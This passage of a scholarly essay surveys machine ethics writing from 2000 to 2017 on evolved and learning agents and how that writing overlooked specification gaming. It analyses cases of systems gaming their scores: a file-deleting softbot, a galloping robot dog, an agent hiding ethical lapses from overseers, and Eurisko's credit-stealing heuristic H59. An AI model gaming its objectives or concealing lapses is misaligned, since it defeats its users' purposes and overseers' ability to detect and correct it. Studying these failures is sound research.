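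### Hall on evolved consciences

In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall extends the evolutionary account of morality to machines more intelligent than people. He observes that many dealings among social animals resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which the best choice for the individual is bad for the group. A rule that people obey against their own interest can make their society prosper, and other societies may then imitate it. Hall thinks moral codes have built up in this way and can contain wisdom about long-term effects that no member of the society understands. He warns that people who revise their codes tend to "fix" them to suit their own interests.

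Hall also warns against trying to protect people by giving machines special instructions to favour humans, because a machine smarter than its programmers would find any loophole or possible reinterpretation. He recommends giving machines a general ethics that they would have reason to accept.

This warning is close to the lesson of the evolved exploits, except that Hall's machine gets round a rule because it is clever. The exploits show that a simple search is enough, since Sims's falling creatures got round their rules without understanding anything. A reader of Hall might miss this and conclude that loopholes become a problem only when machines approach human intelligence.

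Near the end of the essay, Hall asks why people should not let AI systems evolve consciences on their own. He expects that they eventually would, but that most societies of AI systems would first destroy themselves because their early ethics led them to waste too much time fighting. He does not want to wait, and would rather people study their own moral sense closely enough to build something like it into machines.

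He therefore objects that evolution is slow and wasteful, but does not consider whether it might produce the wrong thing. That worry is hard to state within his theory because he identifies the general good with the "fitness or dynamism" of a society. He counts numbers, military power and the ability to spread ideas among the signs that a code has succeeded. If the good is whatever makes societies prosper in competition, then selection between societies can hardly fail to produce it. Readers who think a powerful, expanding society can be wicked will see a gap between what such selection rewards and what they value.

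Hall relies on competition between whole societies, whereas selection in Ray's Tierra acted on individual programs, so Tierra's parasites are not a direct counterexample. But anyone who wanted to evolve machine consciences would have to explain why selection between societies would prevail over selection between individuals. Hall's bibliography includes Axelrod's book and the paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser, but not Ray's work or any report of an evolved exploit.

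### The softbot that deleted files

Computer scientists who worried about harmful agents approached the problem through formal logic. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The paper describes an imaginary software robot, or "softbot", that is told by its user to reduce disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

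The softbot meets the literal goal but defeats the user's purpose, so it fits the definition of specification gaming that Krakovna and colleagues published 26 years later. However, it is a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, and it does not evolve.

Weld and Etzioni proposed to give the planner constraints as well as goals. The stricter kind, which they call "dont-disturb", forbids the agent to make a condition C false anywhere that it was true at the start. If W₀ is the state of the world when the agent receives its orders and Wⱼ is the state after its j-th action, the constraint requires that

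if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ, for every j.

The agent does not have to repair violations that already existed. For the softbot, C might require that every file is still on disk or has a copy on tape. If the planner considers deleting paper.tex, it checks the effects of the deletion against C and finds a violation unless the file is on tape. It can then add a step that copies the file to tape, or look for another way to free space. If it finds no safe way, it must refuse the order.

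A weaker constraint, "restore", only requires the agent to clean up by the time it finishes, for example by recompressing any files it had to unpack. The user's goal takes priority over this constraint.

Weld and Etzioni also considered giving the agent a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. They preferred constraints because an agent that seeks the best plan may have to examine every plan, which takes too long, whereas their agent can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal without breaking a rule. Their reason was computing time, but the choice may also reduce gaming, since an agent that stops early is less likely to find an extreme solution. Even so, their softbot could delete the wrong files without being an optimizer.

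Their method assumes that the agent knows the initial state of the world completely, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that every action has predictable effects. They called the paper "a call to arms" and left it to others to relax these assumptions.

### Gordon's verified evolving agents

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) answered this call for agents that change their own behaviour. She noted that agents need to learn because designers cannot foresee every situation, but that learning makes agents harder to predict. Her solution was to let agents alter their plans with evolutionary operators and to check each altered plan against written constraints.

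Each plan is a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows. In each state the agent may take certain actions, and the arrows show which state comes next, depending on what the agent and the others have just done. Gordon's main example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. The far rover collects samples and passes them to an intermediary rover, which takes them to the lander.

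The procedure has four stages:

1. A designer writes the initial plans, or an evolutionary algorithm evolves them in a simulated environment.
2. A program called a model checker searches every situation that the plans can reach and tests whether the constraints hold. Someone repairs any plan that fails.
3. The agents go into the field with the best plans. When conditions change, an agent applies one evolutionary operator to its plan, such as deleting an arrow or changing the condition on it.
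4. An agent checks the altered plan. If it breaks a constraint, the agent tries a different operator or repairs the plan.

Gordon studied two types of constraint. An invariance constraint requires that something never happen. For example, the intermediary rover must never deliver samples while the lander is transmitting to Earth. A response constraint requires that one event eventually follow another. For example, after the far rover delivers samples, the lander must eventually receive some.

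Checking everything again after each change can take too long for an agent in the field, so Gordon looked for changes that need no check. Her central proof treats a plan as the set of all action sequences it allows. A plan satisfies a constraint if every sequence in the set does. Deleting an arrow can remove sequences from the set but cannot add any, so the new plan still satisfies every constraint that the old one did. If the lander's transmitter breaks, for example, the agent can delete the transmit action without checking the plan again.

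For agents that follow a single plan, she obtained these results:

| Change to the plan | "Never" constraints | "Eventually" constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow, or narrow its condition | Preserved | Preserved |
| Move a condition to another existing arrow from the same state, or to an arrow that loops back to that state | Preserved | Not guaranteed |
| Add an arrow, or widen its condition | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
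| Move a condition to a new arrow that leads to another state | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The changes in the second row don't let the agent reach any new actions, so it still can't reach a forbidden one. But they can create a loop in which the agent waits forever, so the required response never comes. When several agents each have a separate plan, only the changes in the first row keep their guarantee.

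The proof for deletions implies that a plan allowing no action sequences satisfies every constraint, because it contains nothing that could violate one. Gordon notes that the learner must separately make sure that its plan is not useless, but leaves the method to later work.

For the other changes, she wrote algorithms that recheck only the part of the plan that a change can affect. She tested them on randomly generated plans for three agents, with up to 45 states each, on a workstation of the time. The largest speedup, nearly half a billion times, came from rechecking response constraints after a change that widened the condition on an arrow. For the largest plans, a full check took about 48 minutes on average, and the specialized check took about 6 millionths of a second.

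The fast check achieved this by being overcautious. It never approved a plan that broke the constraint, but half of its results on the largest plans were false alarms that rejected safe changes. Gordon considered this acceptable because an agent could try many other changes in the time one full check takes. Other gains were smaller. After a general change to one agent's plan, rebuilding the joint plan and rechecking response constraints was about eight times faster than starting again.

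### Would verification have caught the exploits?

Gordon's method can catch specification gaming when someone has written down the intention the agent would violate. She gives "Never delete a user's file" as an example of a testable constraint, which would stop Weld and Etzioni's softbot. She also mentions antivirus programs that evolve to fight viruses and might become like viruses themselves. A search that rewarded such programs only for destroying viruses could well favour one that copied itself from machine to machine. A rule against unauthorized copying would exclude that program.

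Most of the published exploits surprised the people who ran the searches. Sims could have added a constraint against falling over once he had seen it happen, but by then he could also have corrected the fitness function. A constraint has an advantage over a penalty in the fitness function, because a candidate cannot make up for breaking it by scoring well on something else, but the designer still has to foresee what to forbid.

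Simulator exploits are another difficulty, because a model checker tests the plan against a model. Feldt's brake programs already had a written limit on cable force, and a verifier with the simulator's overflow fault would have proved that the programs exploiting the fault stayed within that limit. Gordon's automata describe the order of actions and leave out most of the physical world, so they could not represent an evolved radio that picks up signals from nearby computers.

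Gordon writes that evolutionary algorithms can produce plans that achieve an agent's goals to a high degree, but that these plans still need verification before anyone can rely on them, because learning has side effects and several simple agents can interact in complex ways. The ethicists of the time did not make this point. She does not add that selection favours whatever raises the score, and she cites no exploit. The evolutionary work she cites includes David Fogel's automata, which evolved to play the prisoner's dilemma, so even this engineering paper took its example of evolved agents from the literature on cooperation. Her checks guard against some specification gaming, but she did not adopt them for that purpose.

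### The 2002 symposium on safe learning agents

By 2002 enough researchers shared Gordon's concern to hold a meeting about it. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) made "Safe Learning Agents" one of the nine topics of its spring symposium series, held in Palo Alto, California, from 25 to 27 March. The ten papers in AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* cover subjects such as driver assistance, control theory and learning in primates, and none has evolution in its title. One contributor argued that safe agents are those whose learned behaviour people can predict and analyse, and recommended logic-based learning over methods that rely on emergence. That advice would rule out most evolved controllers, but the reason would be their opacity.

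Shapiro and Shachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, treated the relation between a user and a machine as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates work to another whose interests differ. The user tries to set incentives that lead the agent to serve the user's aims. Shapiro and Shachter also allowed for a machine that perceives and acts on the world differently from its user, and proved that the conditions for trust between the two can always be created. The fitness function in an evolutionary algorithm is a similar incentive, but the designer applies it to a whole population of candidates and keeps those that score highest.

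The symposium paper that came closest to specification gaming, Jensen and Lesser's *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents* (2002), was about groups of agents. Jensen and Lesser examine what they call the local improvement assumption, which holds that if one agent improves its own performance while the others' performance stays the same, the whole system improves. They discuss four ways this can fail, including the tragedy of the commons, in which agents overuse a shared resource.

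In their example, ten agents share a processor with a capacity of 100 units. Switching between agents uses 2 units per agent, which leaves 80 units for useful work, exactly what the ten agents need. When an eleventh agent joins, switching uses 22 units and only 78 remain. The new agent can now get some work done, but the system as a whole does less than before.

If S is the newcomer's own performance and V is the system's, joining raises S and lowers V, the pattern that Skalse and colleagues later called hackable. Jensen and Lesser recognized that "a poorly-designed measure of local performance" can cause the same failure more simply. They listed it among the relatively simple violations and moved on to more complex ones, reasonably, since their subject was interactions between agents. But the remark suggests that they saw a bad measure as an ordinary design mistake, whereas the evolved exploits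 had shown that such mistakes can be hard to notice and repair.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) treats evolution as a question about blame in *The Responsibility Gap*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology*. He argues that people can fairly hold someone responsible only if that person knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible if it does not work as specified, and the operator is responsible for how they use it if it does. But a machine that changes its own rules while it operates may do things that neither of them could predict. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed for such actions, and he calls this the responsibility gap. He thinks society will not give up learning machines, so morality and law will have to deal with the gap.

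To support the claim about control, he describes how programming has changed. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every statement and can find and correct every error. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, the programmer no longer decides the order of execution but can still read the rules. A trained neural network stores its knowledge as a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly. Learning by trial and error removes the boundary between training and use, so the machine keeps changing after delivery.

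Matthias then introduces genetic algorithms with the example of a program that must find its way through a maze. The genome is a list of turns, such as right, left, left, right. The algorithm starts with a large population of random lists. It removes "organisms" that wander without success or hit the walls too often, and it lets those that move forward without collisions or circling reproduce. After a while, some organisms can cross the maze.

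This example has the conditions for specification gaming, though Matthias does not point this out. The organisms are meant to reach the exit, but he describes them as earning reproduction by moving forward without hitting walls or going in circles. A designer who scored only that behaviour might get organisms that pace back and forth in a long corridor and never reach the exit. Matthias does say that the solutions "are not necessarily optimal", which allows for an unnecessarily long route but does not cover organisms that succeed at a different task.

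Matthias overstates how much control the designer loses in moving from genetic algorithms to genetic programming. He says that the designer of a genetic algorithm at least defines the symbols and what they mean, but that in genetic programming, where evolution produces a program, the designer "loses even this minimal amount of control". The designer still chooses the elements from which programs can be built, such as the arithmetic operations in Eiben and Smith's example of evolved formulas, and writes the fitness function. Feldt could not predict the code of his brake controllers, but he decided how heavily to penalize an overrun or an excessive force. Matthias never lists the fitness function among the things a programmer controls. He attributes selection in the maze to "limiting factors in the simulated environment" without mentioning that someone chose those factors.

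The omission matters most in Matthias's example of a robot dog. Sony had sold the AIBO, a four-legged robot pet, since 1999, and Matthias cites a report from that year by Hornby and colleagues with the "autonomous evolution" of its gaits in the title. He imagines an advanced version that keeps changing its gait to improve its overall performance. It discovers that galloping reduces friction with the ground and makes the battery last longer. While galloping around the apartment, it runs into a small child and injures him.

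Apart from the terminology, this is very close to specification gaming. The dog's performance measure includes battery life but not the safety of children. Its search finds a gait that improves the measure but reduces that safety, which the manufacturer certainly cares about. Like the softbot that deleted files, the dog does achieve its stated goal, so the case is less blatant than that of a creature that scores for walking by falling over. But the general remedy, as with the creatures, is to change the score or restrict what the search may try.

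Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents who switched the robot on, or nobody is responsible. The evolved exploits could have supported him insofar as experienced researchers did not foresee what their own searches would produce, and Thompson could not fully explain his circuit even after taking it apart. They could also have been used against him, because Sims had published a warning about the general danger ten years earlier. A manufacturer who lets a robot optimize its gait in people's homes can expect it to neglect whatever the score leaves out, and can test for speed and collisions before selling it.

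Matthias has a partial reply. He holds that responsibility requires knowledge of the particular facts, and that statistical knowledge, such as that 97% of elevators work almost optimally, does not settle who is responsible for a particular failure. But he concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a dangerous type of elevator without proper warnings. The disagreement is therefore about whether someone who can foresee the kind of harm, but not the occasion, knows enough to deserve blame. In the case of the dog, it seems reasonable to think so, since a toy that runs fast around small children is an obvious hazard whatever algorithm controls it. The responsibility gap looks more convincing for harms that nobody could have described in advance.

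His explanation of why learning machines go wrong also differs from specification gaming, because he attributes their mistakes to exploration. A machine has to try things in order to learn, and some of them will fail, even if it eventually approaches the best possible behaviour. On this view, harm should become rarer as the machine learns. But when the score is faulty, further learning can make the harm permanent, because the machine's search has succeeded, as the dog's has by the time it gallops.

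The same confusion affects his example of an elevator that learns to reduce waiting times and leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Matthias treats this as an error made before the elevator has found the best policy, but the best policy could also do it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the building has 1,000 passengers a day and the score is their average wait. One wait of 1,800 seconds adds only 1.8 seconds to the average. If ignoring the 34th floor for half an hour saves the other passengers two seconds each, the score improves, and the elevator will learn to do it again. The manufacturer could prevent this by changing the score to penalize very long waits, and a person can answer for that decision.

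Besides the report on the AIBO's gaits, Matthias cites several technical papers on evolved robot behaviour. His source for learning by trial and error is *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (1999). The citation does not show that Matthias knew of any exploit, because the paper is a survey of methods, not a report of one that went wrong. It does show that an ethicist in 2004 was citing a researcher, David Moriarty, who later helped to publish such reports as one of the many co-authors of the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues.

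## What machine ethics texts said about evolution, 2005 to 2017

Matthias had taken his account of evolution from engineering papers, but the founders of machine ethics took theirs mainly from game theory and biology. The 2005 paper by Allen and colleagues cites five works on evolution: Axelrod's 1981 article with the biologist William Hamilton, Danielson's two books, Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and E. O. Wilson's *Sociobiology*.

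### Contacts with evolutionary robotics

In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) put genetic algorithms first in a list of bottom-up strategies. They asked how well such strategies could develop moral judgement in software, but left the question open. The only work of this kind they cite is Danielson's 1992 book.

Wallach read more widely for his own paper, which appeared online in 2007 and in print in 2008. He counts artificial life and evolutionary robotics among the field's research paths, though he thinks artificial life has stagnated. His sources include three roboticists who knew a good deal about evolved or simulated robots, but he did not draw on that knowledge:

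- Stefano Nolfi wrote a 1998 article on evolutionary robotics that stands in Wallach's reference list. The text never mentions it.
- Rodney Brooks had warned in 1992 that programs developed on simulated robots would fail on real ones. Wallach cites a later book by Brooks, for the idea of building robots out of simple behaviours.
- Jordan Pollack's laboratory had evolved robots in simulation and then manufactured them. Wallach cites a talk by Pollack on a different subject, the danger of machines that reproduce themselves. Pollack thought this danger smaller for robots than for nanotechnology or engineered germs, because people could interrupt the supply of parts.

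Wallach, Allen and Smit also cited a 2002 paper on robot control networks by Phil Husbands and two colleagues. Husbands had helped show in 1995 that evolved controllers can come to depend on unrealistic noise in a simulator. The founders of machine ethics therefore knew that evolutionary robotics existed, and a reader who followed up the references to Brooks or Husbands could have quickly found research on the reality gap. But none of these citations concerns a case of specification gaming.

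Wallach also hoped that breakthroughs in evolutionary computing would help to combine the many faculties a moral machine might need, such as reasoning, social skills and the ability to read emotions. But Thompson could not fully explain even an evolved circuit of 32 cells. If evolution combined whole faculties, a designer would find it much harder to tell which part of the result produced its score, and how.

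### The puzzle of the goal

In a talk he published early in 2007, Wallach (2007) reported that genetic algorithms and evolutionary robotics had had some success, but he found it hard to see what the goal of such a system should be. He asked how one would describe the survival of the "most moral", or of the just. He raises the same doubt in his paper.

Anyone writing a fitness function for morality would first face the difficulty of defining it. But Wallach does not discuss what a search would do with a slightly wrong definition, so a designer who reads him might conclude that the work is done once philosophers agree on a definition, or that a rough one is good enough until then.

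In the 2006 article, Allen and colleagues write that engineers are very good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but that "there's no clear task specification for moral behavior". They give the example of a good robotic vacuum cleaner, which cleans floors with little supervision. The evolved exploits cast doubt on the claim about engineers. Moving fast over the ground, stopping an aircraft and producing a steady oscillation all look like well-specified tasks, and in each of them the search found a way to score without doing the task. The vacuum cleaner was a poor example too, because a cleaning agent scored on the dirt it collects can dump the dirt back on the floor and collect it again, as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had pointed out by 2003 in the standard textbook on AI.

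The article's explanation of harm also hardly accounts for gaming. The authors argue that a machine that causes harm in ignorance may not be blameworthy, but that to minimize harm it must be aware of the possible consequences and choose its actions accordingly. Such awareness would help only if the machine's selection rule already penalized the harm. The robot dog in Matthias's example could know that a child was in the way and still raise its score by galloping, because the score left out harm to the child.

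Several of their other remarks come nearer to the lesson of the exploits:

- Rules would give a machine a "bounded morality" that works only in situations its designers predicted. This is the weakness of written constraints that Gordon's method shares.
- A child's upbringing does not reliably produce a moral adult, so training may not reliably produce a moral machine.
- In a proposed "moral Turing test", a judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine. The machine fails if the judge can pick it out more often than chance would allow. Allen and his co-authors note that resemblance to humans might be too low a standard.

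The objection to the Turing test concerns a gap between what the test measures and what it is meant to measure. However, the authors were considering the test as an examination for finished machines. If a designer used it as a fitness function, machines that copied ordinary human dishonesty would score well, and so might machines that did too little of interest for a judge to distinguish them from humans.

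Wallach comes closest to describing specification gaming in a remark on greed. He suggests in the talk that computers might make better moral decisions than people because they lack base motives, unless someone programs those in. He then calls this a major presumption when the agents are to evolve, since "Greed may be essential to evolution." He thus recognizes that selection could produce a trait the designer would reject, but because he attributes greed to evolution as such, he stops short of the lesson about scores. The exploits depended on particular scoring rules. Sims's falling creatures had no motives, and a different rule would have removed the advantage they gained by falling.

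One of Wallach's own suggestions would have benefited from the comparison. To hold a machine responsible, he writes, designers might make it reject any action that sets back its goals, and then make ethical lapses count as setbacks by answering them with a delay, less access to information or a shutdown. Suppose that a lapse gains the machine g points, that the penalty costs it L points, and that overseers notice the lapse with probability d. On average the lapse pays whenever

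g > d × L.

With g = 10, L = 50 and d = 0.1, the expected penalty is 5, which is less than the gain from the lapse. The designer hopes that the machine will stop lapsing, but a search can do equally well by finding lapses that nobody notices, which lowers d. Wallach asks for controls that a machine cannot override, but a machine can conceal its lapses without overriding any control.

### *Moral Machines* and its readers

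Wallach and Allen brought these ideas together in *Moral Machines* (2009), the first book to survey the field. Its seventh chapter covers evolution and learning and lists several limitations of both. In *Developmental Ethics*, a course page at Grinnell College, Weinman asks students to choose the most serious of these limitations.

The first of its two relevant warnings is that the conditions in which human morality evolved are "likely to be very sensitive to features beyond humans' control". Someone who tried to evolve morality again in a computer might get a different result from a small difference in the setting. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the number of rounds alone can determine whether tit-for-tat spreads or dies out.

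Danielson quotes the second warning in his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews: an agent whose moral capacities evolved in a virtual environment will not necessarily do well in the physical world. This is the reality gap applied to moral agents, and it is the clearest overlap between the book and the engineers' experience. Wallach and Allen, like Brooks, warn that a simulated design may fail to transfer. They do not add, as Sims did, that selection will favor designs that exploit the simulator's mistakes.

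Danielson objected that the sentence assumes a robot. Many of the agents in the book are programs that run on networks, and for them the virtual environment is the real one. He thought it should be easier to build software that respects privacy than robots that do, because designers can label data and record who looks at it. He is right that such programs have no physical world to fail in, but they can still satisfy a bad specification, as the softbot that deleted its user's files would have done. Danielson had used genetic programming in the 1990s, but he did not criticize the book for leaving out evolved exploits. His criticisms concern its definitions, its emphasis on autonomy and its reliance on human morality as a model.

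The blogger Bayesian Investor came closer to that complaint in *Moral Machines* (2009), another review of Wallach and Allen's book. The book reports an argument that any AI would value humans because their diversity of ideas helps it explore more possibilities. The reviewer asks what would stop the AI from tampering with human minds to increase their diversity. This describes specification gaming without using the term, since the AI gets more of the quantity it values in a way that defeats the reason for wanting it to value that quantity. The reviewer thought Wallach and Allen missed this because they imagined minds too much like human ones. The objection uses no evidence from evolved systems, so a reader in 2009 could reach the general lesson by reasoning alone.

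### A medical adviser that learned from cases

In an interview for *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen recalled that his work on machine ethics began with the technical question of whether a computer could calculate what theories such as Kant's or Bentham's require. Most working systems in the field came from similar questions and did not involve evolution.

Among the best known is MedEthEx, an adviser for medical dilemmas built by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson with their colleague Chris Armen. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, present it as a first step towards machines that follow an ethical principle. It handles one kind of dilemma. A competent adult refuses a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: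 to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. The adviser works as follows:

1. The designers describe a training case by giving each of the two actions a whole number from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on each duty.
2. They record which action ethicists consider right.
3. A program searches for a rule that chooses the right action in every training case. The method, inductive logic programming, produces rules that people can read.
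4. For a new case, the user answers questions about the patient, and the program turns the answers into numbers and applies the rule.

The rule compares the two actions duty by duty. For example, a patient refuses an antibiotic and will probably die without it. In one version the refusal is fully autonomous and based on a lifelong religious belief, while in the other it is based on a false rumour.

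| Action | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again (either version) | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept a fully autonomous refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Accept a refusal based on a rumour | −2 | −2 | +1 |

Suppose the program has learned two clauses, so that one action beats another if it is at least 3 points better on autonomy, or if it is at least 1 point better on avoiding harm and no more than 2 points worse on autonomy. With the religious patient, accepting is 3 points better on autonomy, so the worker should accept. With the misinformed patient, trying again is 4 points better on avoiding harm and only 2 points worse on autonomy, so the worker should try again.

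The designers worked out that their scheme allowed only 18 cases. They trained the program on four, and the resulting rule matched ethicists' judgments on the other 14. The rule was that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a serious violation of the duty to do good.

Such a system could, in a formal sense, game its specification. Let the score S be the number of training cases a rule gets right, and let V be the number it gets right out of all 18 cases. One rule might get all four training cases right but only 11 of the 18, while another gets three training cases right but 17 of the 18. The search would select the first rule, and the designers would be worse off. Skalse and colleagues call this pattern hackable.

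In practice the program had very little scope to produce an unexpected result. The difference between two actions on one duty runs from −4 to +4, which allows nine thresholds, so a clause with a threshold for each of three duties can take only 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 forms. However the program combines these clauses, it can answer 18 two-way questions in at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways, and a person can check any one rule's answers in an afternoon. Thompson's chip had 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible settings. His circuits also responded directly to voltages and temperatures, whereas the adviser received only the numbers that people gave it. The person most likely to game it is a doctor who wants permission to press a patient to reconsider and so describes the refusal as less than fully autonomous.

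Wallach thought the adviser promising but doubted that it could handle the nuances of more complex cases. He had similar doubts about a neural network that the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained to judge short descriptions such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved". Guarini's results were mixed and suggested that a network would also need explicit principles. People who built systems like these had little chance of encountering specification gaming in their own work, because the systems mostly failed for lack of information.

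### Evolving networks on moral data

The philosophers Don Howard and Ioan Muntean are the clearest exception to the field's preference for methods other than evolution. In 2014 they sketched a moral agent in which ethical rules would supply the starting population of a genetic algorithm and candidate actions would compete. Two later papers combine evolution with neural networks. Howard and Muntean's *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (2016) describes an agent that starts from data on how people typically behave and learns to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. In new situations, the agent should act consistently with that data.

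*Artificial Moral Cognition* (Howard and Muntean, 2017) applies the idea to an example based on the ecologist Garrett Hardin's "lifeboat", a crowded boat whose occupants must decide whom else to save. Howard and Muntean also consider extending it to NEAT, a method by Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen that evolves the layout of a neural network and the strengths of its connections.

Such a scheme measures fitness by agreement with a record of human behaviour. This answers Wallach's question about the goal by using examples instead of a definition, but it leaves two gaps. First, typical behaviour is not always right, so a network with a perfect score would reproduce people's common failings as well as their decency. Second, a network can agree with the record for the wrong reason. If 80 of 100 recorded rescues were permissible, a network that answers "permissible" to everything scores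 80%. Such a network is useless, but it is easy to find and scores better than most of its neighbours, like the straight connection from input to output that held up Thompson's search.

*Artificial Moral Cognition* states in its notes that designers can add constraints to the evolutionary process, but its examples are simplicity, speed and the number of layers in a network, which serve efficiency. The notes also cover bad motives in the people the agent observes, allowing an input that flags a rescuer who takes bribes or wants the passengers' possessions. They describe learning from labelled examples as less exploratory than other kinds of learning, which is a reason to expect less gaming from it, but they mention this only to explain which methods were left out.

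The chapter's omission is more striking than that of the earlier papers because its 124 references include work by Stanley, Miikkulainen, Hod Lipson and Richard Watson, all of whom later helped to write the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues. The references also include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which retells the story of an evolved exploit, Bird and Layzell's radio. Howard and Muntean cited no original report of an exploit, although their chapter proposes to evolve moral agents.

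Researchers have since returned to the approach. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024) describes a genetic algorithm that estimates the weights of moral reasons from cases with known verdicts. The estimates depend on which cases are included. For example, if reason A outweighs B in one case and C in another, weights of 5, 2 and 2 for A, B and C fit both verdicts, but so do weights of 5, 4 and 4. In a new case where B and C together oppose A, A prevails by 5 to 4 under the first set and loses by 8 to 5 under the second. The known verdicts provide no basis for choosing between the two sets unless someone adds a case that separates them.

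### Pereira and Han's evolving populations

A second group of texts used evolution more extensively. AAAI's 2016 symposium at Stanford, *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents*, lists 14 papers. One is by Howard and Muntean. Three are by the computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and The Anh Han with colleagues, one on avoiding or restricting free-riders, one on apology and forgiveness, and one on guilt.

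Pereira separates the individual machine from the population. For the individual he writes logic programs that weigh the consequences of actions and give reasons for a choice. He and Han use evolutionary game theory to study which moral habits can survive in a population of very simple agents. Fitness in these models is the average payoff from games such as the prisoner's dilemma. A typical rule for selection is that an agent with payoff f compares itself with another agent, whose payoff is f′, and copies the other's strategy with probability

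1 / (1 + e^(−β(f′ − f))),

where β sets how strongly payoffs matter. If β is 1 and the other agent earns 2 points more, the probability is about 88%.

Exploitation is a central subject of this work, in the sense of one player exploiting another. Suppose, for example, that players forgive a defection if the defector gives them c points in compensation. With the usual payoffs, a player who defects against a forgiving cooperator and then apologizes gets 5 − c points, compared with 3 for cooperating, so insincere apology scores more than cooperation whenever c is less than 2. Han, Pereira and their colleagues found such a threshold in their more elaborate models, where apology supports lasting cooperation only if the apologizer gives up enough.

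Apologising with a small payment has the same structure as specification gaming. Forgivers want a partner who will cooperate in future, but they test for a payment, and some players make the payment without changing their conduct. These results gave any machine ethicist who knew them a worked example of a test that fails when it is easy to pass. Han and Pereira did not apply the point to their own fitness function, and had little reason to, since like Axelrod they were studying which strategies spread when selection is based on payoff.

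### How much the silence proves

Other exceptions came from writers who were not discussing evolution. Benjamin Kuipers, a roboticist who also contributed to the 2016 symposium, opened his paper with a fictional factory that converts the Earth into paperclips, and he described such stories as catastrophes caused by the unconstrained pursuit of a harmless-looking goal. He stated the danger plainly, but with a thought experiment rather than a real case. The Andersons' collection *Machine Ethics* (2011) reprinted Hall's essay, so his warning that clever machines would find loopholes was available in one of the field's main books. So at least some machine ethicists had noticed the problem of a literal but mistaken goal.

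The narrower claim, that machine ethics texts did not use the evidence from evolved systems, is better supported. No report of an evolved exploit appears in the reference lists of the 2005 paper, the 2006 article, Wallach's paper or Howard and Muntean's chapter. Wallach's remark on greed and the book's warning about virtual environments each state part of the lesson. The designs that would have limited gaming, such as the Andersons' readable rules and Guarini's suggestion of adding principles, were meant to provide accuracy and explanations rather than to prevent gaming.

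Reference lists, however, are imperfect evidence of what authors knew or mentioned. An author can retell a story from a magazine without citing it, and *New Scientist* had covered Thompson's circuit in 1997. An author can also leave out a known case because the article is short or about something else. An overlooked example is most likely to be in the long works, *Moral Machines* and the 2011 collection. A single anecdote in either would disprove the claim that nobody in the field mentioned the exploits, but it could still be true that the field made little use of them.

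The number of texts that omit the exploits is also weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems. Suppose that an author who knew about the exploits had a one in three chance of mentioning them in any given work. If five such authors each wrote one work independently, the chance that none of them would mention the exploits is (2/3)⁵, or 13%, so five omissions would suggest that they did not know. But Wallach, Allen or both contributed to the 2005 paper, the 2006 article, the talk, the 2007 paper and the book. If they had decided once that the exploits were irrelevant, they would have left them out of all five works, so the chance of five omissions is closer to two in three.

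## Writers on AI risk cite evolved exploits, 2001 to 2016

Writers on AI risk had access to the same published record as the machine ethicists and more reason to search it. They expected machines to become far more capable than people, and they warned that such a machine might cause a disaster by achieving a badly chosen goal. Several of them cited real programs that had gamed their scoring. But they cited only a handful, and their earliest example, a program from around 1980, was only partly evolutionary.

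### Eurisko's credit-taking heuristic

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built Eurisko to make discoveries in fields such as mathematics and circuit design. Lenat's *EURISKO*, published in 1983, describes how the program stored each concept as a record with named slots, including one called Worth that held a rating. Its heuristics, the rules of thumb it used to choose what to try next, were records too, so it could rate and rewrite them. If a heuristic had often succeeded, Eurisko might make a more general version, for example by replacing "and" with "or" in its conditions. It then tracked how the new version performed and deleted it if it did badly.

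Like an evolutionary algorithm, Eurisko varied its candidates and kept the better ones, but it was mainly a heuristic search because heuristics chose most of the changes. In one task Eurisko simulated competing organisms, and Lenat saw almost no progress when mutations were random but rapid progress once heuristics guided them.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached nearly the highest possible Worth. Lenat was excited but could not see what it was doing so well. He eventually found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Suppose, with invented figures, that five other heuristics each discover one conjecture worth 800 points, and that a heuristic earns the value of every conjecture that lists it. Each of the five earns 800 points, while H59 earns 4,000 because it is listed on all five conjectures,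 though it discovered none of them.

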